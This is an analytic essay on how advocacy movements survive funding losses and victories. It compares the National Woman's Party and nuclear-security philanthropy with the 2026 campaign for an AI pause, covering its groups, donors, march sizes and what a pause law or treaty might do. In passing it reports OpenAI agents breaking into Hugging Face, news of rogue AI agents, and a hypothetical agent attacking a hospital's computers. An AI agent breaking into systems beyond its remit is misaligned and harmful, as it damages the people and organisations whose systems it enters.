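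The party could not get the new rule enforced. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency responsible, did not take complaints about sex discrimination very seriously. In 1966, delegates to a national conference of state commissions on the status of women wanted a resolution demanding that the agency enforce the ban on sex discrimination as fully as the ban on race discrimination, but officials would not allow it. According to Minkoff, several angry women there then decided to found what became the National Organization for Women (NOW). NOW picketed and recruited members, and in 1968 the agency ruled against separate job advertisements for men and women.

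Four of the ten people who signed NOW's original statement of purpose belonged to the National Woman's Party. The party had therefore maintained a network of people who knew each other, understood Congress and had a demand ready, but it lacked political pressure between the 1920s and the 1960s. NOW drew its wider support from changes the party had not caused, such as the growing number of women with jobs and college degrees. Minkoff also argues that protest needs both surviving organizations and allies in power to spread from one movement to another.

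A group can also lose influence while it still has many members. In 1921 the League of Women Voters and its allies won the Sheppard-Towner Act, which paid for health programs for mothers and babies. Many politicians supported it because they feared women would vote as a bloc. Later elections showed that women didn't, and Congress let the funding end in 1929. The League was still operating in much of the country, but politicians had less reason to fear it.

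### Who paid for the nuclear experts

Many local peace groups closed around the end of the Cold War, but a small community of nuclear-weapons experts kept going, mostly on grants. The number of foundations funding international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. These figures come from a count by Mitchel Wallerstein, then a vice president of the MacArthur Foundation, reported in *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025). The field lost an average of five foundations a year both before and after 1988, so the end of the Cold War can't explain the whole decline.

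Donors also had trouble seeing what their money had achieved. Wallerstein said many analysts doubted that private support had done much to end the Cold War. The W. Alton Jones Foundation and the Ford Foundation were among the funders that later withdrew. Many groups turned to governments for grants, but that money shrank too.

The MacArthur Foundation stayed much longer. Its *Nuclear Challenges* puts its giving at $460 million over three decades, plus $100 million between 2015 and 2020. The later sum was one of its "Big Bets", programs with an ambitious goal and an end date, and aimed to eliminate stocks of material that could go into nuclear weapons. In 2020 an outside evaluation found that the grants had helped reduce nuclear risk, but that there was no clear path to the program's targets for 2025 and 2030. MacArthur told grantees in 2021 that it would leave the field after a final $30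 million.

In Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* (February 2024), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought the timetable was unrealistic, because experts had been working on the same problem since the 1960s. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said a foundation that never ends a program can't respond to a changing world. Each has a point, but a deadline suits a goal that a campaign can reach, such as same-sex marriage, much better than a danger with no foreseeable end. Money wasn't the obstacle, as MacArthur announced in August 2026 that it would raise its charitable giving through 2028 (*Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028*).

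### What MacArthur's exit did

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) reports that private donors had been giving about $47 million a year for nuclear work, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Other estimates, including MacArthur's own, put its share closer to half. The total depends on the year and on which grants people count.

Toma warned that losing MacArthur's grants would do more harm than the size of the funding gap suggested. She estimated the shortfall after 2023 at only about $5 million, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, expected to start giving about $10 million a year, enough to cover most of the loss. But MacArthur had supported several groups that had few other large funders. Its grants also ran for several years and left groups fairly free to decide how to spend them, which made it easier to hire people and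 take risks. Toma expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain".

It is hard to tell how much of that happened. John Tierney directs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which had received MacArthur grants for more than two decades. In July 2021 he wrote to the Center's supporters "with considerable urgency" about the loss of that funding (Tierney 2021, *'A big blow'*). Less than three years later he told Inside Philanthropy that the Center was "very stable" and would adjust, while the head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists told the same reporter that MacArthur's exit was proving disruptive. Tierney had reason to sound alarmed when raising money and confident when talking to the press. Both organizations were also well established. The groups most at risk were those with no other large donor, and any that closed would have had no director left for the reporter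 to interview.

### What replaced it

Carnegie Corporation of New York, another longtime funder, organized a group of donors to share the work. The group promised up to $10.2 million, including $4 million from Carnegie, according to Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025). The other founders were Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Their initial plan covered two years, so the money comes to about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur had been giving.

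Nearly 500 applicants responded to the consortium's first call for proposals. In January 2026 the consortium awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says the promising proposals would have cost more than $68 million, so the grants covered about 8 percent of that cost.

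On the same day, Carnegie Corporation of New York announced $8.2 million for 20 organizations (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded*, 2026). About $3 million of this was its share of the consortium's grants, so the two announcements total about $10.7 million. Not all of that was new money, because Carnegie has funded nuclear work since 1983. But some established groups gained. Carnegie's grants to the Federation of American Scientists rose from $176,000 in 2022 to $2 million in 2024.

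The new donors arrived as the danger seemed to be growing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor under negotiation. Two months earlier, Ploughshares had called funding for the field "dangerously low relative to the risks" in *Steadfast in a Fractured World* (2025). Ploughshares raises money for this work and so has an interest in making that claim, but the consortium's unfunded proposals lend it some support.

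Most of the consortium's money pays for expertise. Its twelve projects include wargames, computer models of escalation and private talks between people from rival countries. Longview believes that a small circle of decision-makers and their advisers shapes nuclear policy, so it funds research that will be ready when "political windows open". The National Woman's Party used its contacts in much the same way in 1964. The approach can work, but the civil rights movement had created the opportunity that year, and nuclear experts have no comparable mass movement to rely on.

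### A few donors or many members

Dues from a very broad membership could replace a large foundation's grants. If each member paid $50 a year and groups spent 30 percent of that on recruiting and serving members, they would need almost 430,000 members to have $15 million a year left over. That is about 4 percent of the number of people who voted for a nuclear freeze in 1982. Recruiting that many would be difficult when the issue is out of the news. But the members would also create political pressure that a grant can't, because it is riskier for a senator to ignore several thousand voters in her own state than to ignore a report.

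Small donations and foundation grants tend to end for different reasons. Members and small donors often leave together when a treaty passes or the news moves on, as SANE's contributors did in 1963. A foundation may keep funding a group through twenty quiet years and then leave because its board has changed strategy. Having several foundations helps less than it might seem. If a group has three, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all three remain after ten years is about 21 percent.

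The consortium only partly reduces this risk. Its members review applications together and can match one another's grants, but each decides for itself what to fund. Joint review helps a good proposal reach several donors at once, but it also means that several of a group's likely funders may read the same criticisms of its work.

Steady funding can also keep ineffective groups open. Toma describes donors who keep an organization on "philanthropic life-support" for years by being its only funder without giving it enough to do much. She has closed an organization herself and thinks some groups should merge or shut. Relying on members' dues is a rough check on this, because people stop paying a group they think is useless, though they may also stop when the issue leaves the news, even if the group is still useful.

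Ploughshares comes closest to combining the two kinds of support. It raises money from donors, including individuals, and passes much of it on to experts and campaigners. It has also tested more hopeful ways of talking about nuclear weapons and joined a public campaign by Ben Cohen, a co-founder of Ben & Jerry's. Ploughshares says the campaign reached millions of people, which could help a movement recruit, though watching a video is a much weaker commitment than paying dues.

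A small core that owns a lasting asset, such as a building, can also depend less on yearly donations. The National Woman's Party bought Belmont House in 1929 with help from Alva Belmont, its richest supporter, who died four years later. Lobbyists for the Equal Rights Amendment were still meeting there in the 1970s.

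## Who funds and joins the campaign for an AI pause

An AI pause is a halt, agreed or imposed, to developing AI systems more capable than today's most advanced ones. People could keep using existing systems. By late 2026, the campaign for a pause could bring a few hundred people to a march, and its best-known group had begun the autumn with only enough money for a few months.

Campaigners' demands have varied. In February 2026, marchers in London wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they support a pause (PauseAI, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports that the organizer of a San Francisco protest that July wanted an international agreement, including China, to stop training more powerful models while researchers worked on safety and narrower uses of AI. In November, protesters in San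 Francisco wanted the United States and China to sign a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities (Zougla, *Σαν Φρανσίσκο*, 2026).

An executive could meet the first demand by issuing a press release, and some executives have already called for the industry to slow down. A treaty against superintelligence would be much harder to get, but it might still let companies train somewhat stronger models than today's, depending on the limit negotiators set.

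### The organizations

PauseAI comes closest to a mass-membership group. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in 2023, and Maxime Fournes, a former deep-learning engineer, now runs it. It had groups in 17 countries by October 2026, according to an article that Formosa Deportiva appears to have republished from the Guardian. National groups plan their own work but have to accept the same core positions, and the central organization can stop them from using the name. The nuclear freeze campaign did not have this control over its chapters. PauseAI wants a binding treaty, and its British group wants an international agency to decide when it is safe to build more powerful systems.

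Pull The Plug, a newer British group, has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, its founders are a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Stop the AI Race, led by the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, organized the San Francisco marches.

The professional lobbying groups don't need large memberships. ControlAI briefs legislators and has roughly ten times PauseAI's budget, according to PauseAI's staff. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) writes policy proposals, and in May 2026 it published a draft agreement modeled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

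Stop AI is the main direct-action group. Its founders started it in 2024 after PauseAI refused to let them organize illegal protests, according to PauseAI in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Police arrested three of its members in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In August 2026 a woman went to jail for a similar blockade, apparently the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action. Pull The Plug also favors direct action, though it describes itself as nonviolent. Its members have interrupted industry dinners and conferences. Fournes calls such tactics "extremely counterproductive" because they let AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal.

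Violence by individuals has made that easier. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack, but it can't fully control who becomes associated with the group, because anyone could join the server. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Fortune (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that people too easily confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force.

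### One name, two organizations

PauseAI US doesn't belong to the international federation. Elmore, who runs it, describes it as a separate legal entity in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, and it works with the other PauseAI groups only informally. According to *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, it wants a global treaty as well as federal and state safeguards.

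The two organizations agree on the main goal but differ in approach. Elmore publicly tells people that working for an AI company is wrong, and has criticized AI safety advocates who cooperate with those companies. Some of these advocates find her criticism personal and unfair. One says he would not give money to PauseAI US while she is involved, or to the international group while it keeps the same name and, in his view, plays down their shared history. Other supporters think the movement needs someone willing to make insiders uncomfortable.

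The split also leaves the international federation without a group in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, and it has none in China either. One potential donor gave this as his main reason for not contributing. Australian volunteers reply that their government could press both countries for a treaty, because it has good relations with the United States and trades heavily with China. That might help, but winning over Australia's government is a slow way to influence the two governments that matter most.

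### Where the money comes from

PauseAI had operated on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, according to da Rui and Fournes (2026) in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. That averages about $200,000 a year for work in more than 15 countries. The nuclear freeze campaign's national office had about $1.3 million a year in the 1980s, when a dollar bought much more.

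In June 2026 PauseAI expected its money to run out in October, but it then heard of a donation that should cover about two more months. Fournes was still speaking as chief executive in October, but it is unclear whether PauseAI has raised enough for 2027. If the money runs out, it plans to go back to being run by volunteers. PauseAI Australia says it would keep going, as many local freeze groups did when their national office shrank.

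PauseAI seems to rely on a few large donors more than many small ones, since a single gift could pay for two months. This kind of funding is risky because an organization with four equal donors loses a quarter of its budget if one leaves. PauseAI has sought more modest sums from smaller donors, such as in a December appeal for €21,000 to fund ten volunteers' stipends in 2026, or about €2,100 each.

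PauseAI also lists a Google grant of $10,000 a month in free advertising. Over a full year, the grant would be worth $120,000, more than half of PauseAI's average annual budget. Google offers such grants to many charities, so this one doesn't show that Google supports a pause, but PauseAI was relying on one of the companies it wants to restrain.

The national groups are just as vulnerable to losing a funder. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and PauseAI's central organization paid for all of it until the end of June 2026. An early appeal to individuals raised about £5,000, enough for less than three weeks. The group still organized a march in November, so it must have found more money or people willing to work unpaid.

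PauseAI US had a similar shock in 2024. Elmore (2024) wrote in *AMA* that she was caught off guard when the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, gave her group nothing in its main round. The fund had previously given the group several smaller grants. She has also said that many charitable funders exclude political organizations.

Pull The Plug's organizers say an anonymous person who works in the AI industry is funding them, and several other campaigns have donors from the technology industry. An employee who owns shares in an AI company would probably lose money in a pause, so her gift is good evidence that she is sincere. She might still prefer a campaign that doesn't single out her employer. Critics of the freeze thought its wealthy donors had made it cautious, and supporters can't easily check for that kind of influence when the donor is anonymous.

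Some people who give to AI safety expect large donations from employees of Anthropic, whose shares have become very valuable. Pause groups can't count on this money, because the employees can also give to safety research or to lobbying groups with milder demands. PauseAI US is especially unlikely to receive it while its director tells people not to work for Anthropic.

Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, had already reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026 and claimed $140 million. Even the lower figure is over 125 times what PauseAI had in its first three years.

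### Marches and sign-ups

A handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest in May 2023. The table shows the reported size of later marches by various groups. Its sources include Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* and rf-news' *San Francisco*.

| Date | City | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen |
| February 2026 | London | About 300 at its peak |
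| March 2026 | San Francisco | A few dozen to a couple of hundred |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | Over 200 in one report, about 350 in another |
| November 2026 | San Francisco | About 150 |
| November 2026 | London | "Hundreds" |

A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) recalled marching through London with "thousands" in February. PauseAI claimed only a little over 300 people, although it had an incentive to report a large number. Pull The Plug's figure of 500 covers the whole day, including a discussion meeting after the march.

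PauseAI UK says attendance at its protests has roughly doubled every seven months. At that rate, February's crowd of 300 would have grown to about 730 by November. A report put the November crowd at "hundreds," which is consistent with that figure but too vague to confirm it. Attendance in San Francisco fell between July and November, but organizers had announced rallies in about 20 cities for November, so the worldwide total may still have risen. If London's crowds kept doubling every seven months, they wouldn't reach a million people until late 2032. PauseAI UK thinks a serious AI accident could bring out a crowd that size much sooner.

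Sign-ups have risen quickly after alarming news. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That week, 681 people signed up. srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* repeats these numbers but credits the Guardian, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

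After people sign up to help, PauseAI invites them to an introductory session. Some of its regular roles take two to five hours a week for at least three months, and PauseAI US asks its local group leaders for five to ten hours. In an undated list of achievements, PauseAI counted more than 2,000 members on its chat server and more than 100 volunteers, or about one volunteer for every twenty members.

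If one in twenty of the 681 became active, PauseAI gained about 34 volunteers from its best week. At that rate, 100 sign-ups a week would bring in about 260 volunteers a year before anyone left. The real share could be much higher, because these people had asked to volunteer, while the chat members may only have wanted to read. But PauseAI had said in June that newcomers were already arriving faster than it could take them in, so many of September's recruits may never have received a task. Fournes also said that many existing volunteers had begun to give far more time. That may help PauseAI more than the sign-ups, since these people already know the work.

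PauseAI US has spread widely for its size. It says it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, far fewer than the nuclear freeze campaign's 1,800 chapters.

### What the allies want

A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. The movement's allies are at least as varied in their concerns, and a pause would satisfy only some of them.

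| Group | What it wants | Would a pause be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety campaigners | No superintelligence until people can control it | Yes, while it lasted |
| Pull The Plug | Citizens' assemblies with binding power over AI | No, even if it liked the result |
| Artists and writers | An end to companies copying and replacing their work | No, because existing models would stay in use |
| Workers worried about layoffs | Protection for their jobs | Partly, since employers could still automate with current AI |
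| Opponents of data centers | Less construction and less use of power and water | Only if companies then built fewer of them |
| People worried about children | Safer products and less reliance on AI in schools | No, because the products are already on sale |
| Opponents of military AI | An end to particular uses and contracts | No, because armies could keep using current systems |

Company staff have different concerns. Some, like Coxon, fear superintelligence, and a pause that also bound their employers' rivals would address that fear. Others object to who buys their employer's technology. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* describes No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign involving Microsoft workers who want the company to stop selling technology to Israel's military. Microsoft could meet that demand without slowing its AI development.

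Data-center opponents may be the largest of these groups. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old conservation charity, says its supporter list has grown from 400 to 4,000 as companies plan at least 21 data centers there. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) reports that nearly 200 activists, including Republicans and Democrats, gathered in Virginia to oppose the buildings. A proposed data center gives people a specific site to fight over, as a planned reactor did in the 1970s. But a company can satisfy the neighbors by building somewhere else, which does nothing to slow AI development.

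PauseAI and Pull The Plug jointly organized the February march, but they want different things. Pull The Plug's *About Us* says the group is not "anti-AI" and wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies and carry out their decisions. An assembly might choose a pause, or better pay for artists and faster development of medical AI. Pull The Plug has called another march for December 5, 2026, with separate sections for climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade-union and student groups. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for regulation and democratic oversight but doesn't mention a pause.

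PauseAI's leaders say that people who joined the February march because of AI's current harms came to support a pause during the discussions afterward. But one participant remembers each table listing its worries and nobody changing their mind, and says the organizers had agreed on the demand before the march began. His version seems more likely, since an afternoon is a short time for strangers to settle on a policy. If he is right, the marchers' shared slogan is weak evidence that they all want a pause.

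Campaigners disagree about whether to welcome this variety. Some AI safety advocates worry that any law that passes will address jobs and data centers instead of extinction. Transformer's article on "normies" argues that these everyday worries may get politicians to listen to warnings about extinction. When Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, handed out leaflets in Brixton, south London, he heard mostly about sloppy office work and schoolchildren losing the ability to think. Young people were more likely to bring up AI killing everyone. PauseAI could probably recruit more of the people he met by talking about schools, but more of its members would then care most about a problem that a pause wouldn't address.

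### What the public thinks, and how much it cares

Americans clearly viewed AI negatively by the spring of 2026. In April, Transformer reported on an NBC News poll in which AI had a lower net rating among voters (positive views minus negative ones) than Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. But people can dislike AI for reasons such as bad customer service or stolen artwork, so the poll doesn't show how many want a pause. It also doesn't measure how important voters consider AI, which would take a question like Gallup's about the country's most important problem.

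How often people contact politicians about an issue is a rough measure of how much it matters to them. PauseAI US says it has held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. Spread evenly across the 535 members of Congress, those calls and emails would come to about nine each over the group's whole history. In Australia, surveys found that about four fifths of people were concerned about AI's harms, but a politician's staff told a PauseAI volunteer that no constituent had ever raised the subject with them.

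Even a sympathetic politician may want to hear from more voters before acting. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI at its Brussels conference in February 2026 that she agreed with the group but needed more public support.

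## What winning a pause would do to that campaign

No binding pause on frontier AI existed in early December 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill for one, but Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, reports that both chambers' versions were still in committee. States have gone further than Congress, but the laws Tam describes in *United States* require safety plans, incident reports and audits rather than a halt. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it does not restrict research.

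Any account of what a win would do to the campaign is therefore a forecast. A small test came in the autumn of 2026, when AI companies accepted part of the campaign's argument and began to act on it.

### A company slowdown, a law or a treaty

A voluntary slowdown is the easiest win to get, and campaigners arguably have a partial one already. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*), and the head of OpenAI publicly backed the idea. Amodei gave specific figures on November 30. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, from November to January.

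Amodei doesn't call this a pause, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". A skeptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Anthropic has begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company, so they could in principle check the 14-day rule, but only while Anthropic lets them in. An agreement among several companies to slow down would cover more of the industry but might break competition law, the problem addressed in Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026).

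A national law would bind every company in the country. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal safety and review process is running, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twice that many operations to train, so the limit is well below what today's most advanced models use.

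Other bills would slow development without stopping it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican. It would let a Commerce Department office limit how fast models' capabilities grow. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once, but most of the law would take effect only after 18 months.

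Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that President Trump opposes binding rules and that overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 House members in January. Even if all of them voted for a pause, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican House members. Congress could also attach limits to a spending bill that the president has to sign to keep the government running.

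PauseAI wants a verified treaty. Its *Theory of Change* calls for a worldwide halt until people know how to develop frontier AI safely and under democratic control, and its leaders want inspections and a permanent body to enforce the halt. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries would probably need a deal.

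The argument that a win would weaken the campaign rests on four premises: alarming news brings in recruits, a pause would reduce such news, donors and allies would move to other causes, and opponents would suffer visible losses and organize.

### Alarming news and recruitment

There is good evidence that bad news recruits people over periods of a few weeks. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, PauseAI's sign-ups quadrupled in August and September 2026 as reports of rogue AI agents appeared, and peaked in the week Jacob Coxon resigned. But people who join in a frightening week may not stay, and the years after 2023 show what can happen when the news calms down.

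In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking companies to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company stopped. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration was a symbolic concession because it restricted nothing. Britain also founded an institute to test AI models.

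Governments then shifted their attention, and by the Paris summit of February 2025 they were talking mainly about investment. The United States and Britain declined to sign even a mild joint statement there. The public stayed about as worried as before. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in late 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and was still 50 percent in mid-2025. But PauseAI's London protest that summer drew only a few dozen people, and the group had never had much money. While the news was quiet, widespread concern did not produce a large movement or much funding for one.

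Some people concluded that the warnings had been false alarms. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that the "doomer" account had been wrong, because no leading model had rapidly improved itself and left its rivals behind. Campaigners could not reply that a pause had prevented such a takeoff, because there had been no pause. The quiet years were evidence that models of that generation would not cause a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence about later models. A quiet year after a pause would be weaker evidence about the danger, but many people would probably still conclude that the warnings had been false alarms.

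### After the companies' pledges

If the promises of autumn 2026 had reassured people, activity should have dropped from September onward. Weekly sign-ups would be the most useful evidence, but PauseAI does not seem to have published a figure since that month's peak. There is no sign that turnout collapsed, since the "hundreds" who marched in London in November were at least roughly comparable to February's crowd. In October, campaigners also called a national walkout in the United States to "Freeze AI".

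AI mattered to voters in November's midterm elections, but it wasn't their main concern. In a poll cited in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in how they voted. More people said this about corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran and immigration enforcement. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the vote against Trump's party.

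Voters were clearest about data centers. According to the Center for AI Safety, 44 of 45 completed local votes went against building them. Landes reports that about 33 restrictive measures passed, and the two counts would agree if the other 11 votes rejected particular projects. These votes were mostly about electricity bills and noise, so they are weak evidence of what voters think about a pause.

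The campaign's most committed supporters did not stand down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 while driving toward a cliff in fog. After seeing the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. If AI needs six more generations of models to reach dangerous abilities, as he supposes it might, the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but still wants companies to pause as soon as possible.

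Writers who already wanted a pause are the least likely to be satisfied by a small concession, so their reaction doesn't show how the much larger number of people who had only begun to worry in August responded. The news also stayed bad. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The events of that autumn therefore show what followed a weak promise during an alarming period, whereas a real pause might bring a calmer one.

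### What could still go wrong during a pause

A halt to training would end one kind of alarming news, the release of models with dangerous new abilities, but not accidents and crimes involving existing models. OpenAI had already trained the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, and a pause would let companies keep running agents like them.

These incidents would probably help the campaign less than they do now. If an existing agent broke into a hospital's computers, the obvious remedy would be better security or tighter limits on that agent. Opponents could even say that the hospital needed a stronger model to defend it. Amodei already argues that carefully built AI is among the best defenses against dangerous AI. Companies would also have time to fix weaknesses. Anthropic says its delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If a long pause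 did the same across the industry, incidents might become rare, and the danger would seem to have passed.

Breaches of the pause could give the campaign better news stories, because they would show that people were still trying to build what the rules forbid. A fixed limit on computing would also weaken over time. The Center for AI Safety notes that engineers can make models more capable without using more computing power. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could do what once took 8 × 10²⁵. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit to preserve the pause, and campaigners would have to explain to supporters why a law they had won needed changing.

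Thermostatic response would probably also lower demand for new restrictions. Wiblin cites a finding that 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. A pause would give many of the 67 percent what they wanted.

### What fewer sign-ups would do

The membership equation shows how long PauseAI might last with fewer recruits. The assumptions are that it has 300 active volunteers on the day it wins, that one in twenty people who sign up becomes active, and that 5 percent of active volunteers leave each month. In June the group reported about 200 sign-ups a month, and after the Hugging Face attack there were about 430 a month. During a quiet pause there might be 50 a month, but that figure is a guess.

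| Sign-ups a month | Volunteers after one year | After two years | After two years if 10% leave each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | 360 | 390 | 220 |
| 200 | 250 | 230 | 120 |
| 50 | 190 | 120 | 50 |

If 5 percent of its volunteers left each month, PauseAI would need 15 new ones a month to keep 300, and getting them would take 300 sign-ups. That is 3,600 sign-ups a year, as many as five or six weeks like its best one in September would bring, and a pause that worked might not produce even one such week.

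The group could also get a larger share of the people who sign up to become active. With only 50 sign-ups a month, it would need 30 percent of them to become active instead of 5 percent. That is ambitious but may be possible. PauseAI has been turning away help because it lacks the staff to train people, and a quieter year would give its organizers more time for each newcomer. People who sign up when AI is out of the news may also be more committed.

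### Donors and allies with other causes

Large AI safety donors may be less likely than the public to lose interest. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the best known, funded AI safety work years before most voters had heard of it. But a pause could leave such donors with less to give. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that both men's fortunes depend heavily on AI, as do those of donors who work at AI companies.

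Chen asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80 percent of their value. Suppose a donor has $100 million, 70 percent of it in AI shares, and gives away a tenth of the total each year. After the crash the donor would have $44 million, and still giving a tenth would mean $4.4 million a year instead of $10 million. One commenter on Chen's questions suggested that money might matter less if AI had slowed. That may be true of some safety research, but a campaign defending a pause would need money most at that point.

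PauseAI would lose less in a crash than groups that already receive such money. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), a roundup of grassroots groups, still described them in late November as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates used to run one of these groups, so the assessment isn't neutral, but it suggests that the companies' pledges had brought the groups little new money.

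The volunteers and staff now entering AI safety may also leave after a win. In a November appeal, Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers group 80,000 Hours, asked people working on global health and animal welfare to switch to AI safety and promised they could return "if we get through this". Many of them would see a pause as the time to go back, since their old causes would still need them and nobody could fairly accuse them of giving up.

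Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 18 partner organizations, including National Nurses United, Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. Most of them existed for other purposes and would probably return to them after a pause.

Complaints about jobs and data centers would outlast a pause, which would keep many of the coalition's members active but wouldn't necessarily give them a reason to defend the pause. A union could decide to use its political influence for something else, such as limits on automation with existing AI. But job losses can still lead people to the wider issue. PauseAI has been running a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", and its French group used it to collect more than seventy personal testimonies and bring in six partner organizations. That campaign could continue during a pause, but it would need a new explanation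 of how stopping future models helps someone who has already been replaced by a current one.

### Opponents and renewal votes

Opponents of AI regulation organized before anyone had won a pause, forming Leading the Future in 2025. The group had money early on but later weakened. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says the group reported no new donations in the quarter before the midterms, while committees backing AI safety had become major funders.

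A binding pause would raise the stakes for far more people. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its investors would notice at once if a pause cut the share price, and chipmakers would lose sales, but nobody could point to the disaster the pause had prevented.

Some companies might still accept a pause that also bound their competitors. They could go on selling their existing models, and the leaders would worry less about losing their lead. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning it announced its delay. That is poor evidence about a longer halt, because the delay was short and index funds had to buy the stock that day. Companies that had fallen behind would have more reason to object, since a pause would stop them from catching up.

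Regular renewal votes would give supporters a date to organize around and journalists a reason to return to the subject, but they would also give opponents repeated chances to end the pause. If supporters had a 90 percent chance of winning each vote, and the pause ended the first time they lost, it would have about a 59 percent chance of surviving five votes and a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. Supporters would do better with a compulsory review after which the pause continued unless Congress voted to end it, because they would still have a deadline but their opponents would have to assemble the majority.

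The Sanders–Casar bill has neither arrangement. Its pause would last until the federal review process was running, so the decisive argument would be over whether that process was good enough. As in Edelman's example of the regulated industry, companies would follow that argument closely and most voters would not.

### What campaigners plan to do after a win

PauseAI's leaders have thought about keeping a pause in force, though not in much detail. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, they say they want a constituency that can make good policy "durable after it passes" and protect a pause by making sure violations have consequences. PauseAI UK also says it wants to keep up public pressure "long enough to matter".

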